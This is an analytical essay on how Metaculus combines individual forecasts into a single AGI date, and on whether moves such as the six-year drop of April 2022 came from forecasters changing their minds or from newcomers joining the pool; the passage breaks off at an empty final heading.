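# Changing forecasters or changing minds: who is behind the moves in Metaculus AGI forecasts

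## How Metaculus turns individual forecasts into one AGI date

Metaculus is an online platform where anyone with an account can put probabilities on future events. It poses questions with fixed criteria, combines the answers of everyone who forecasts, and scores each forecaster once the outcome is known. Two of its questions are about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI has no agreed definition. It loosely means an AI system about as capable as a person across most intellectual tasks, but on Metaculus each question's criteria determine what counts as AGI.

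Metaculus shows a single running date for each AGI question. That date can move even if no forecaster changes their mind, because people join, leave, or forecast once and never return. People who follow AI often take a fall from 2040 to 2035 to mean that forecasters now expect AGI five years sooner, but a change in who is forecasting could also cause it. How far such a change can move the date depends on how Metaculus combines the forecasts.

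### The two questions

*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) is the easier of the two AGI questions. The Anthony account apparently belongs to Aguirre. The question, number 3479 on Metaculus, opened on 18 January 2020 and closes on 1 January 2200. To meet its criteria, a single system must pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize, an award for chatbots that pass as human, and score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common-sense reading. It must also reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission test, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data, and learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen.

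The strong AGI question, number 5121, is Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). It opened on 23 August 2020 and closes on 24 December 2199. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* preserves a copy of the criteria, which a single system must meet. It must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio. Given a suitable robot body, it must assemble a 1:8 scale model Ferrari from instructions written for people. It must also average at least 90% on a broad question-and-answer dataset by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, and do well on a set of programming problems.

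Neither question requires a system that could do most human jobs, so both dates are for something narrower than "when AGI arrives" suggests. Some of the strong question's wording must have been added after it opened. The Hendrycks dataset dates from September 2020, a month after the opening, and the text specifies a "circa-2021" model kit. Metaculus discourages edits to open questions because they can change details that existing forecasts depend on. The first forecasts on the strong question may therefore answer a slightly different question from the later ones.

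### What a forecaster submits

On a date question, each forecaster draws a probability distribution instead of entering a single year. The distribution is a curve showing how likely the event is at each point in the range. In the tool that *Chimeric forecasting* describes, the forecaster starts with one logistic curve, which is bell-shaped with rather heavy tails, then drags a square to set its middle and two circles to set the 25th and 75th percentiles. They can add up to four more curves, each with its own weight, so someone who thinks AGI will come either around 2029 or not for decades can draw two humps. If the range has an open end, the forecaster can also leave some probability beyond that end.

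How wide people draw these curves depends partly on the tool. In *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak*, McAndrew, Majumder and colleagues (2024) studied 1,275 forecasts by 442 people on six Metaculus questions in 2022. Several of the paper's contributors worked at Metaculus. On questions with a logarithmic axis, curves that looked sensible on the screen had very long right tails when converted to a linear scale, possibly longer than the forecasters intended. The pooled forecast also kept probability on outcomes that were already impossible. A week before the deadline for the question about cases in Canada, it still put a tenth of its probability below 38 cases, when the true count was already 260.

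The AGI questions show the same thing to a very small degree. In July 2025, the combined forecast that Metaculus displayed for the weak question still had 0.1% of its probability on dates before March 2020. That is too little to matter, but the width of people's curves in general does affect the headline date.

### From many curves to one date

Metaculus calls its combined forecast the Community Prediction. For a date question, Metaculus arrives at it as follows:

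1. Keep only the latest forecast from each person, and leave out anyone who has withdrawn.
2. Number these forecasts by age, from n = 1 for the oldest to n = N for the newest.
3. Give each forecast the weight e^√n, then divide by the sum of all the weights so that the shares add up to 100%.
4. Average the distributions using those shares. The result is a mixture, a single distribution made of everyone's curves.
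5. Find the date by which the mixture has accumulated 50% of its probability. This median is the date people quote.

The site leaves bots out by default. It doesn't weight forecasts by track record, so a new account's first forecast counts as much as an update from someone with years of good scores. Metaculus also ran a second aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction, which weighted people by past performance, but retired it in November 2024. The Metaculus Prediction had been only slightly more accurate, at least on questions that resolved in 2021, where its Brier score (a measure of squared error, so lower is better) was 0.107, against 0.108 for the Community Prediction.

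Metaculus's display for range questions, which include dates, supports step 4. The site draws a community density next to the forecaster's own, and lists quartiles and the probability beyond an open bound. For the strong question in August 2025, it showed a median of July 2032, quartiles of November 2027 and December 2041, and a 1.4% probability of a date after 2199. A median of everyone's medians would give only a single date. Metaculus also describes the Community Prediction in brief as based on "the median of user forecasts weighted by recency", but that description fits yes-or-no questions, where each forecast is one number.

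The two methods can give different answers. Suppose one camp of forecasters holds 60% of the weight and spreads its probability evenly from January 2027 to January 2031, while the other 40% spreads its probability evenly from 2035 to 2055. The weighted median of the individual medians is January 2029, the middle of the first camp's range. The mixture reaches 50% five-sixths of the way through that range (0.5 / 0.6), in May 2030. If the first camp becomes less sure and spreads its probability evenly from January 2025 to January 2033, its own median is still January 2029, but the mixture's median moves to September 2031. So the published date can shift by 16 months because people became less certain, even though no one's median changed.

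The rule appears to have been stable. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, described the Community Prediction as a plain average weighted by recency, and forecasters who compared pooling methods around then used the same e^√n weights. Metaculus's current help pages say that roughly √N people have to predict or update to change the aggregate substantially, as those weights imply. None of these sources dates back to January 2020, so we can only assume that the same rule applied for the first year or so.

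### Who holds the weight

The function e^√n looks gentle, but with many forecasters it is steep. Take the strong question in August 2025, when Metaculus listed 1,741 forecasters, and suppose for the moment that all of them still had a forecast standing. The square root of 1,741 is 41.7, so the newest forecast has weight e^41.7. The forecast numbered n = 100, counting from the oldest, has weight e^10. The ratio is e^−31.7, or about one part in sixty trillion. (The hundredth-newest forecast is another matter. It keeps about 30% of the newest one's weight.)

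To find how many recent forecasts carry half the total, add up the weights. The sum of e^√n over the oldest m forecasts is very close to the integral of e^√x from 0 to m, and the substitution u = √x turns that into

2(√m − 1) · e^√m

plus a constant too small to matter. For all 1,741 forecasts this gives 81.45 · e^41.725. For the oldest 1,685 it gives 80.10 · e^41.049. Dividing the second by the first gives 0.983 × e^−0.676, which is 0.50. The oldest 1,685 people therefore share half the weight, and the newest 56 hold the other half. The same calculation gives the rest of the distribution:

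| Newest forecasts | Share of all forecasters | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06% | 1.2% |
| 42 (about √N) | 2.4% | 40% |
| 56 | 3.2% | 50% |
| 100 | 5.7% | 71% |
| 183 | 10.5% | 90% |
| 355 | 20.4% | 99% |

The half of forecasters with the oldest predictions, some 870 people, together hold between three and four millionths of the total weight, so they have practically no influence on the date.

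As the pool grows, a smaller share of forecasts holds half the weight. In a pool of 100, the newest 12% of forecasts hold half the weight, compared with the newest 3% in a pool of 1,741. The number of people in that group still grows, but only in proportion to the square root of the pool's size.

On a busy question with e^√n weights, every new forecast cuts the share of all the existing ones by about 1.2%, and 56 new forecasts cut it by half. The AGI date therefore looks more exposed to being reset by a few dozen recent visitors than to being "sticky", or slow to take in news. Sempere and Lawsen argued that community predictions are sticky because scoring rules reward people for copying the community figure on many questions, and such people seldom come back to update. Their proof concerns a simple unweighted average, where the worry is sound, and it may also hold for Metaculus questions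 that attract little traffic.

The forecaster count beside the date doesn't show how few people determine it. Metaculus listed 1,437 forecasters in total on the strong question in December 2024, 1,499 by February 2025 and 1,741 by August. The label and the steady rise both suggest a cumulative count of everyone who has ever forecast, although a count of standing forecasts could rise in the same way if arrivals outnumbered withdrawals. If the count is cumulative, fewer forecasts are standing than it shows, and fewer people hold half the weight. With only 500 forecasts standing, the newest 29 would hold half. Either way, "1,741 forecasters expect AGI in 2032" is a misreading, because at most a few hundred people were setting that date and several dozen of them held half the weight.

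### Four ways the date can move

Given this rule, the Community Prediction on an AGI question can move in four ways:

- Revision. Someone whose forecast already counts submits a different one.
- Entry. Someone forecasts on the question for the first time.
- Withdrawal. A forecast drops out, because its author removes it or because it lapses under the site's automatic withdrawal rule.
- Ageing. A forecast that nobody renews loses weight as newer ones arrive above it.

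Of entry, withdrawal and revision, only revision involves a forecaster changing their mind. Metaculus's help pages include an example of the other two, meant to explain scoring. Alex puts 80% on an event and Bailey puts 60%, so the Community Prediction is 70%. On the second day Cedar joins at 20%, which lowers it to 60%. After the third day Bailey withdraws, which lowers it to 50%. The Community Prediction has fallen by 20 percentage points, though none of the three has changed their mind.

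A forecast ages as other people submit newer ones and push it down the ranking, so the faster they submit, the faster it ages. If nobody touched the question for a year and no forecast lapsed, every weight would stay the same. A forecaster can reverse the ageing by reaffirming, which means submitting the same forecast again. The forecast then returns to the top of the ranking at full weight, and the date may move even though the only person who acted has not changed their mind.

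Withdrawing a forecast usually matters least. Removing one from the older half of the pool has no visible effect because it had almost no weight. Removing one of the newest forecasts takes away about 1.2% of the total weight.

The effect of a revised forecast depends on how much weight the old one still had. When someone who forecast last week updates, the new curve replaces one that still had weight, so the aggregate changes according to the difference between the two. When someone returns after four years, their old curve has no weight left. The new one enters with a weight of 1.2%, as a first-time forecaster's would, and its effect depends on where it lies relative to the current aggregate, whatever the person believed before.

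This can even move the published date in the opposite direction from a forecaster's own. Suppose someone forecast 2060 in 2020, stopped forecasting, and returned in August 2025 with a median of 2045. Their date is now 15 years earlier, but it still pulls the aggregate later, because the aggregate median then stood at July 2032. If they put 10% on AGI before July 2032, they are 40 points below the aggregate's 50%. A 1.2% share of that gap lowers the aggregate's probability by about half a percentage point. The aggregate spread 25 points over the roughly nine and a half years between its median and upper quartile, so half a point moves the published date later by at most about two months.

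A confound is a second factor that varies along with the one under study and could produce the same result. When the factor under study is people changing their minds, the confound is turnover, which is change in whose forecasts count through entry, withdrawal or loss of weight. The two are likely to occur together. A striking new AI model gives existing forecasters a reason to revise and also attracts new ones, who may have come because the model impressed them. Both could have contributed to the drop of April 2022, when the date moved six years earlier while the pool of forecasters grew by a quarter.

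The public figures are consistent with either explanation. Between December 2024 and August 2025, the number of forecasters on the strong question rose by 304. If all those newcomers still had active forecasts in August, then forecasts made since December filled at least the top 304 places in the August ranking, which carry 98% of the weight. But some of those places may have belonged to earlier forecasters who came back to update. Depending on how many did so, and when, the newcomers' share of the weight behind the August date could be anywhere from close to zero to 98%.

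## How to separate changed minds from changed membership

An analyst with each person's forecasts could work out how much of a move came from newcomers and how much from people changing their minds. They would pick a calendar date, such as 1 January 2035, and track the aggregate probability of AGI by then.

### Splitting a change in probability

Let F(t) be the aggregate probability of AGI by date t. Write F0 for its value at the start of a period and F1 for its value at the end. Three groups of people contribute to it:

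- Stayers have a forecast that counts at both the start and the end.
- Leavers had a forecast that counted at the start, but they have withdrawn it, or it has aged until its weight is negligible.
- Entrants forecast on the question for the first time during the period.

Now take the average probability within each group, using Metaculus's recency weights. S0 and S1 are the stayers' averages at the start and the end, L0 is the leavers' average at the start, and E1 is the entrants' average at the end. Let l be the leavers' share of the total weight at the start and e the entrants' share at the end. Stayers hold the rest both times, so

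F0 = (1 − l) · S0 + l · L0 = S0 + l(L0 − S0)

F1 = (1 − e) · S1 + e · E1 = S1 + e(E1 − S1)

and subtracting gives

F1 − F0 = (S1 − S0) + e(E1 − S1) − l(L0 − S0).

S1 − S0 is the change among forecasters who were present throughout. The e term is the effect of entry, and the l term is the effect of exit. Together, these two terms make up the composition effect.

Suppose the stayers give AGI by 2035 a 40% chance at the start and a 44% chance at the end. The leavers give it 15% and have a fifth of the weight at the start. The entrants give it 65% and have a third of the weight at the end. The aggregate rises from 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 15 = 35% to ⅔ × 44 + ⅓ × 65 = 51%.

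| Part of the move | Calculation | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Revision | 44 − 40 | +4 |
| Entry | ⅓ × (65 − 44) | +7 |
| Exit | −0.2 × (15 − 40) | +5 |
| Total | 51 − 35 | +16 |

Because the aggregate passes 50%, the median date moves from after January 2035 to just before it. Only a quarter of the rise came from the stayers, and their forecasts alone, at 44%, would have left the median after January 2035.

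The entry term depends on both the entrants' weight and how far their forecasts differ from the stayers'. If the entrants had also forecast 44%, they would have had no effect, even with a third of the weight. Rapid growth in the pool is therefore not enough to show a composition effect.

The formula measures how far the stayers moved, which differs slightly from how much their movement contributed to the final aggregate. The stayers moved up 4 points, but they hold only two thirds of the weight by the end, so undoing their revision would lower the final aggregate by 2.7 points. The 4-point figure is the relevant one for judging whether people changed their minds.

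The formula also does not show what caused the revision. If newcomers push the Community Prediction up and some stayers then move towards it, the formula counts the stayers' moves as revision, even though the newcomers' entry caused them. Metaculus users can hide the Community Prediction in their settings, but anyone who leaves it visible can copy it.

### Why the median date is harder to split

The formula works because the aggregate probability is a weighted average of individual probabilities. The median date isn't an average of people's medians, so the formula doesn't work for it.

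Suppose everyone in a pool spreads their probability evenly from January 2030 to January 2050, which makes the median January 2040. They then move the end of the range to January 2040, so their own median becomes January 2035. Meanwhile, entrants take 40% of the weight and spread their probability evenly from January 2028 to January 2030, with a median of January 2029. Applying the formula to these medians would give 5 years of revision and 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 years of entry, for a new median of August 2032.

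The actual median is September 2031. By January 2030 the entrants have supplied 40 of the 50 points needed for the median. The stayers supply 6 points a year after that, so the last 10 points take a year and eight months. If the entrants had put all their probability between 2026 and 2028, the formula would have given an earlier date, but the actual median would still be September 2031.

To measure the effect of entry in years, an analyst can recompute the median without the entrants and compare it with the published median. Here the recomputed median is January 2035 and the published one is September 2031, so entry moved the median three years and four months earlier. This method requires the individual forecasters' curves, or at least the stayers' combined curve.

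With probabilities the parts always add up, but the split varies with the date chosen. In the same example it looks like this:

| AGI before | Start | End | Revision | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2030 | 0% | 40% | 0 | +40 |
| January 2035 | 25% | 70% | +25 | +20 |
| January 2040 | 50% | 100% | +50 | 0 |

In this example, the calculation attributes the whole change to newcomers if it is done for 2030 and to changed minds if it is done for 2040. Real curves overlap more, so the contrast would be milder, but the calculation is still worth doing for several dates. The median date at the start of the period is a natural choice, because the aggregate curve started at exactly 50% for that date.

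### When only some stayers update

Even S1 − S0 can include movement that doesn't come from anyone changing their mind. A stayer who submits a forecast gains weight relative to stayers who don't. Suppose half of the stayers' weight is at 50% and half is at 30%, for an average of 40%. The people at 50% all reaffirm their forecasts without changing them, which raises their share of the weight to 70%, and the others do nothing. The average is now 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 30 = 44%, the same 4-point rise as in the worked example.

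To separate the two, let w0 and w1 be a person's share of the stayers' weight at the start and the end, and p0 and p1 their probabilities. Summing over all stayers,

S1 − S0 = Σ w0(p1 − p0) + Σ (w1 − w0)p1.

The sum with p1 − p0 measures the effect of revised forecasts, with weights held at their starting values. The sum with w1 − w0 measures the effect of the change in weights, which accounts for all 4 points in this example.

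With Metaculus's weights, such shifts can be very large. If 50 of 100 forecasters return to the question, they end up with about 96% of the weight. Using the starting weights would almost ignore the revision of someone who comes back after several years. To find out whether people changed their minds, it may be better to count every stayer equally, though the result will no longer add up to the move in the aggregate.

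Forecasters also choose when to return, and those who return may differ from those who don't. Someone whose view has shifted has more reason to log in and change their forecast than someone who still agrees with their old one.

Suppose 100 people each put a 40% chance on AGI by 2035. After a new model comes out, 30 of them move to 60% and the other 70 stay at 40%, so the group's average belief rises to 46%. But if only the 30 submit new forecasts, they hold about 84% of the weight, and the Community Prediction rises to 57%. The aggregate has moved 17 points while average belief moved 6, even though no one joined or left and every forecast is honest.

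The forecasts on file could also understate how much the group has moved, because some of the 70 may have changed their minds without recording it. An untouched forecast may mean that its author still agrees with it, has changed their mind, or has forgotten about the question. The "reaffirm" button on Metaculus would distinguish these cases if everyone used it regularly. Automatic withdrawal hardly helps on the two AGI questions. By default, a forecast lapses after 10% of a question's lifetime, which is about 18 years for these questions because they stay open for about 180.

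### What data each method needs

The full decomposition needs the most data. Two other methods need less, but each measures only part of the change.

| Method | Data needed | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Full decomposition | Every forecast, with a lasting user ID, the time, the whole curve and any withdrawal | Revision, entry, exit, and shifts in weight among stayers |
| Aggregate without entrants | The curves standing at the end, their order, and whether each author had forecast before the period | Entry |
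| Matched panel | Two answers from the same people to the same question | Revision |

*Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recomputed Metaculus's aggregate forecasts using only part of the pool. For yes-or-no questions, it compared the Community Prediction with versions made from only the best 5, 10 and up to 30 forecasters, and with versions made from everyone else. The post divided forecasters by past performance, but an analyst could instead divide them by the date of their first forecast.

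A forecast's weight depends on its place in the ranking, so removing people can change the weights of the forecasts that remain. For example, suppose that of 100 standing forecasts, the oldest 51 come from stayers, the next 48 from entrants, and the newest from a stayer who updated today. Number 51 has about 6% of the newest forecast's weight. If the analyst removes the entrants and renumbers the rest, the two become numbers 51 and 52, and the older one has 93% of the newer one's weight. Keeping the original weights and scaling them up gives the S1 in the formula, while renumbering gives what Metaculus would have displayed if the entrants had never come. The two results can differ a lot, so the analyst has to specify which method they used.

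In a matched panel, researchers ask the same people again, as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) does, and compare each person's answers, so they don't need the weights. This also reaches people who wouldn't have returned to a website by themselves, although some will still skip the later survey. A panel can't explain a particular move on Metaculus unless its members resemble the people whose forecasts moved the date.

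### What outsiders can get

On the strong question's page, Metaculus shows the aggregate forecast and the total number of forecasters, but no breakdown by person or by date of joining.

Metaculus also has an API, through which programs can fetch its data. At the API's official launch, Metaculus (2023) advertised aggregate forecasts on more than 7,000 questions. The fullest current description is from a third party, SkillsCat, whose *Metaculus API* is a set of instructions for software agents (as of July 2026). Anyone with an account can get a token and request a question's history. For each period, the history gives the number of people contributing and their aggregate forecast, weighted either by recency or equally. A gap between the two aggregates would show that recent forecasts differ from older ones, but not whether newcomers made the recent ones.

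The Metaculus API gives the number of unique forecasters on a question and the number of forecasts submitted. In April 2026, Metaculus API documentation hosted on Mintlify used as its example a question about COVID-19 deaths with 546 forecasters and 2,760 forecasts. At least 2,214 of those forecasts, or 80%, came from people who had already forecast on the question. Comparing both totals for the strong question at two dates would show how many repeat forecasts arrived alongside newcomers, such as the 304 people who joined between December 2024 and August 2025. It wouldn't show the newcomers' share of the weight, because some of the repeat forecasts would be their own.

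The history alone may allow a rough split. If the number of forecasters rises by one between periods, someone has joined. If it falls by one, someone has withdrawn, and if it stays the same, someone has probably updated or reaffirmed a forecast. An API response from March 2025 for RyanBeck's *What will world real GDP growth per capita be* (2022), a group of questions, shows how this would work. For the 2023 question, the number of forecasters rises one at a time from one to eight over the first eight periods. The median fell from 1.97% growth to 1.73% when the fourth forecaster joined, and rose back to 1.95% when the fifth did. If the response leaves out no intermediate steps, those moves came entirely from new forecasters joining.

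In principle, an analyst could even work out what each newcomer forecast. A new forecast leaves the older ones in the same proportions to one another. If it takes a share a of the weight, then

F_after = (1 − a) · F_before + a · p, so p = F_before + (F_after − F_before)/a.

In a pool of 1,741, the newcomer's weight a is about 1.2%, so their probability p is the old aggregate plus roughly 80 times the change. Calculating this requires the aggregate's whole curve before and after the newcomer joins, but in the growth example the API gave only the median and an interval for past periods. The download also leaves out some of the history by default, though the user can change this setting. A forecaster who returns after a long absence would be another problem, because the aggregate would move as if someone new had joined while the contributor count stayed the same.

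It is unclear whether ordinary users can download other people's forecasts. According to SkillsCat, the download for a single question includes a file of "individual and aggregated forecasts", but SkillsCat doesn't specify whose individual forecasts an ordinary account receives or whether they carry user IDs that stay the same over time. Only Metaculus-approved users can request particular people's data, and only they and site administrators can download a whole project. The Metaculus documentation on Mintlify lists commands for submitting and withdrawing forecasts, but none for reading other people's.

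There are partial ways around this. A user can look up which questions a given person has forecast on through the API, and could build a list of members by doing so for many people. Repeating the search later would identify the entrants, but not their forecasts. People can also attach their latest forecast to a comment, which carries a name and a time. Those who did so more than once would form a small matched panel, though presumably of unusually engaged forecasters. Older data is harder to compare because Metaculus reorganised the API in 2024. *Updates to Metaculus API* explains that the change renamed the forecaster count and moved or removed several fields for the aggregate, so saved responses from before and after don't line up directly.

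Even a clear break in the forecasts is ambiguous if individual forecasters can't be identified. Hassoun, Powell and MacKay (2024), in *Kairosis*, analysed 650 Metaculus questions using data that didn't identify individual forecasters. Their method looks for the most recent moment at which the distribution of forecasts changed. It sorts the forecasts into five equal bins between 0% and 100%, compares the counts before and after each possible moment, and gives more weight to forecasts made since a likely break. On a question about whether Donald Trump would still be president in 2019, it found a probable break in early August 2017. Hassoun and colleagues interpret such breaks as new information changing what forecasters believe, but a group of newcomers with different views would produce the same break. The method is intended to produce a better current forecast, which doesn't require distinguishing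 the two explanations.

Metaculus makes private data available to researchers on request, and the software library described in niplav's *Iqisa* includes code for handling it. Metaculus has also published its website code, including the aggregation code, though the accompanying database contains only example data. A full decomposition therefore looks feasible for someone with approved access, but a search of Metaculus notebooks, question comments and forum threads found no published cohort analysis of either AGI question.

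## April 2022: a six-year drop while the pool grew by a quarter

On 12 April 2022, *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (Leong, 2022) reported that the Metaculus date for the first AGI had moved six years earlier, to 2036. The post appeared on the forum of effective altruism (EA), a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, many of whom worry about AI. Within hours, Basil Halperin asked in a comment whether earlier forecasters had changed their dates or new forecasters with shorter timelines had joined.

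### Which question fell

Leong wrote only of "the first AGI", which could mean either of Metaculus's two AGI questions. In the comments, Ryan Carey described the criteria as four tasks for one system, all almost solved already. Both questions set four tasks, but "almost solved" fits the question with an SAT paper and an Atari game better than the one that requires assembling a model Ferrari.

The medians show that the weak question was the one that fell. A week later Gaensbauer (2022), in *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines*, asked forum members which dates they had in mind. A user called nicolenohemi answered on 20 April with 2032 for the weak question and 2045 for the strong one, and warned of an inflow of new forecasters. If the strong question's median had been 2036 on 12 April, it would have had to rise by nine years in eight days. Scott Alexander's *Mantic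 Monday 4/18/22* (2022), on Astral Codex Ten, also identifies the weak question as the one that fell.

### From 2032 to 2047 and back

Before that, the weak question's date had already risen from a low of 2032 in August 2020 to a high of 2047 in October 2021, according to Greg Colbourn, another commenter on Leong's post. A user called AllAmericanBreakfast noted that it was still at 2032 in November 2020, so the 15-year rise took less than a year. Colbourn wondered whether people had pushed their dates back because OpenAI had not announced GPT-4. Turnover among forecasters could have caused the rise just as easily, though nobody in the thread suggested it.

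By the start of April 2022 the date had slipped back to about 2043. Alexander later listed the AI results that followed as the likely triggers for the drop: DALL-E 2, which draws pictures from a description; Google's language model PaLM; and Chinchilla, a model whose paper argued that developers had been training AI systems inefficiently. *[RETRACTED] It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022), an anonymous response on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI risk, put more than 30% on AI being three to seven years from extremely dangerous capabilities. On 10 April its author withdrew the call for a fire alarm but stood by the probabilities. By then the widely read economics blog Marginal Revolution had spread the alarm beyond the forum with its post *When Can/Should We Pull the Plug?* (2022).

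One commenter on *[RETRACTED] It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* objected that the Metaculus forecasts had hardly changed. Another replied that the median had gone from 2043 to 2039 in a week, on slightly fewer than 18 forecasts. New Savanna's blog post *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022) covers the months that followed, during which its author kept checking Metaculus and adding the latest date.

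| When | Median on the weak question | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 2032 | |
| October 2021 | 2047 | |
| Mid-March 2022 | | 284 |
| Start of April 2022 | 2043 | |
| About a week later | 2039 | 298 |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | 354 |
| 19 April 2022 | November 2032 | |
| 21 April 2022 | January 2032 | |
| 19 June 2022 | January 2029 | |
| 9 December 2022 | October 2027 | |

The six-year drop was therefore the middle part of a longer drop, in which the forecast date moved 11 years earlier in about three weeks, back to where it had been in 2020.

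The median could also move by months in an afternoon. On 19 April, New Savanna recorded it as November 2032 at about 2 pm and 14 June 2032 at 4:42 pm. In a pool of 354, the newest forecast has about 2.8% of the weight. A newcomer certain that AGI would come before 2032 would add 1.4 percentage points to the aggregate probability of that outcome. This would bring the median forward by roughly four months, so one or two people could have caused the whole move.

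### What sixty newcomers could have done

Halperin noted that the number of forecasters had risen 25% in a month, from 284 to 354, which he called a crude metric. AllAmericanBreakfast counted about 60 forecasters who had joined in the previous few days.

With weights of e^√n, the oldest 294 of 354 forecasts have this share of the total:

(√294 − 1)/(√354 − 1) × e^(√294 − √354) = 0.91 × 0.19 = 0.17

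That leaves 83% for the newest 60. If the newest 70 forecasts all came from the month's newcomers, they would have 87%.

The 83% is an upper bound for 354 standing forecasts and 60 newcomers, because it assumes the newcomers hold the 60 most recent places. Any earlier forecaster who updated after some of the newcomers had joined would push those newcomers down the ranking. If 60 earlier forecasters updated during the same days, evenly mixed with the newcomers, the newcomers' share would be 49%. If those 60 all updated after the last newcomer had joined, it would be 15%.

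Even with 83% of the weight, newcomers could have caused the drop only if their forecasts differed enough from everyone else's. A rough calculation gives the shift they needed to produce. When the median was 2039, the aggregate probability of AGI within eight years, or by about 2030, was 30%. The probability therefore rose 20 points between 2030 and 2039, or about 2.2 points per year. If the rate was the same when the median was 2042, the probability of AGI before 2036 was about 37%. To cause the drop on their own, newcomers had to raise that probability to 50% while everyone else's average stayed the same.

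| Earlier forecasters who updated | Newcomers' weight | Chance of AGI before 2036 that newcomers had to give |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 53% |
| 60, mixed evenly with the newcomers | 49% | 64% |
| 60, all after the newcomers | 15% | over 100%, so impossible |

In the first case, 60 newcomers who thought 2035 about right would have been enough to cause the drop without anyone changing their mind. In the last case, newcomers could not have caused it alone, and existing forecasters must also have moved to earlier dates. The public counts are compatible with all three cases.

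The pool grew by only 14 forecasters between mid-March and the reading of 298, yet it received almost 18 forecasts in the last week of that period. Unless withdrawals offset some arrivals, at least two or three of those forecasts were updates by people who had already forecast, possibly newcomers adjusting their first attempt. So some people probably revised or reaffirmed their forecasts while the median fell from 2043 to 2039, but those updates need not have caused the fall. As the 14 most recent forecasters, newcomers would have had 35% of the weight, which is enough to move the median four years if they expected AGI somewhat sooner than the others did.

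The times of each person's first and latest forecasts would be enough to work out the newcomers' share of the weight. If that share were near 15%, newcomers alone could not have caused the drop.

### Papers or panic

Leong thought the papers probably explained the drop, and Colbourn suggested that forecasters had treated PaLM as the equivalent of GPT-4. Alexander was less sure, because the new systems did not seem to him like bigger advances than GPT-3 or the first DALL-E, and he had seen four or five equally exciting results in the past decade. He found it odd that this batch had cut the expected wait from 20 years to 10.

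The drop would be less surprising if newcomers drove it. Earlier forecasters had seen the first DALL-E in January 2021, and the forecast date drifted later for most of that year, so a better version gave them only a modest reason to halve the expected wait for AGI. Someone forecasting for the first time in April 2022 would register years of conclusions about AI all at once. Still, the earlier forecasters may have changed their minds abruptly after several results in a row.

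Alexander's other candidate was an information cascade, in which people adopt a view because others around them hold it. Many of those who forecast AI on Metaculus read LessWrong, he noted, and an earlier debate there between the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano had moved a related Metaculus question by a few percentage points. At the start of April, Yudkowsky had posted that he expected AI to kill everyone, probably fairly soon. The post contained little new about dates, but according to Alexander it left many readers far more frightened than before. AllAmericanBreakfast suspected much the same: the papers, the panic on LessWrong and attention from Alexander's blog had sent a crowd to the question. Whether these people had thought it through or were following one another, he could not tell. (The *Mantic Monday* post itself came out six days after the date reached 2036,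 so it can only have contributed to the later part of the fall.)

Individual records would show who moved the date, but not whether they had good reasons. A newcomer may have read the Chinchilla paper closely, while someone who had forecast since 2020 may have copied the crowd. Only the forecasters' own explanations could show why they changed the forecast.

The April papers may not have been the whole cause, because the weak question had already fallen from 2047 to about 2043 before most of them appeared. A commenter on Leong (2023), *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, plotted the strong question's history, and the writer gwern saw a similar reversal in it. The date rose throughout 2021 and seemed to start falling in December, months too early for PaLM or Chinchilla. Another commenter, dsj, replied that the data were too noisy to identify the month, and pointed out that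 some forecasts from early 2022 gave later dates than those from the end of 2021. The objection is fair, and it leaves the start of the decline unexplained on both questions.

Yudkowsky assumed that the same people had changed their forecasts. In a tweet quoted in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022), he mocked forecasters for updating slowly in "excruciatingly predictable directions". The criticism applies if the same people produced both the 2042 and 2036 dates. If newcomers made the date earlier, the existing forecasters may not have updated at all, and the newcomers may have held their views for years.

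### Would real money have made a difference?

Halperin added that both kinds of change are informative, and that they would be equally informative in a real-money prediction market. But he thought that on a forecasting platform the move could "just" be a composition bias.

The idea behind this is sound for a prediction market. As Metaculus explains in contrasting such markets with its own system, people buy or sell shares when they think the price implies too low or too high a probability. Suppose a share pays $1 if AGI arrives before 2036, and newcomers push its price from 37 cents to 50. Anyone who still believes in 37% can now sell at an expected profit. If the price stays at 50 cents, the people who believed in 37% have either changed their minds or run out of money or interest. On Metaculus, someone who disagrees with the newcomers has nothing to sell. They can reaffirm their forecast,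 but it then has only the weight of one recent forecast, and many people will not know that the date has moved.

But traders have limited money, and this brings the composition effect back. Take traders who bet to make their money grow as fast as possible in the long run, a strategy known as the Kelly rule. A trader with money W who believes in probability p, when the price is q, will buy

W(p − q) / (q(1 − q))

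shares, or sell that many if the number is negative. Purchases and sales must balance, so W(p − q) summed over all traders has to be zero. The price is then the average of everyone's beliefs, weighted by their money. If the old traders have $1,000 between them and believe in 37%, and newcomers arrive with another $1,000 and believe in 63%, the price goes to 50 cents. Nobody has changed their mind, just as in the Metaculus case.

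A trader's weight in a market comes from money, while a forecast's weight on Metaculus depends on how recent it is. A trader who bought shares two years ago and forgot about them still has money in the market, whereas a forgotten Metaculus forecast counts for almost nothing once enough newer ones arrive. Newcomers to a market also have to risk money in proportion to their influence, which ought to discourage people who are only following the mood. But a single rich newcomer could move a small market a lot, while on Metaculus everyone's newest forecast starts with the same weight.

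Distant dates weaken the case for markets further. Someone who in April 2022 put the chance of AGI before 2036 at 37% could have bet against it at 50 cents, for an expected payout of 63 cents. That is a gain of 26%, but over almost 14 years it comes to 1.7% a year, a poor return for tying up the money. Many traders who disagreed with the new price would not have traded.

Halperin's remark therefore holds for a market with plenty of money and a short wait for the answer, where people who disagree can and will trade against a wrong price. A market on the weak AGI question was not guaranteed to have either, and its price alone would not have shown whether earlier traders had changed their minds.

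### One forecaster's account

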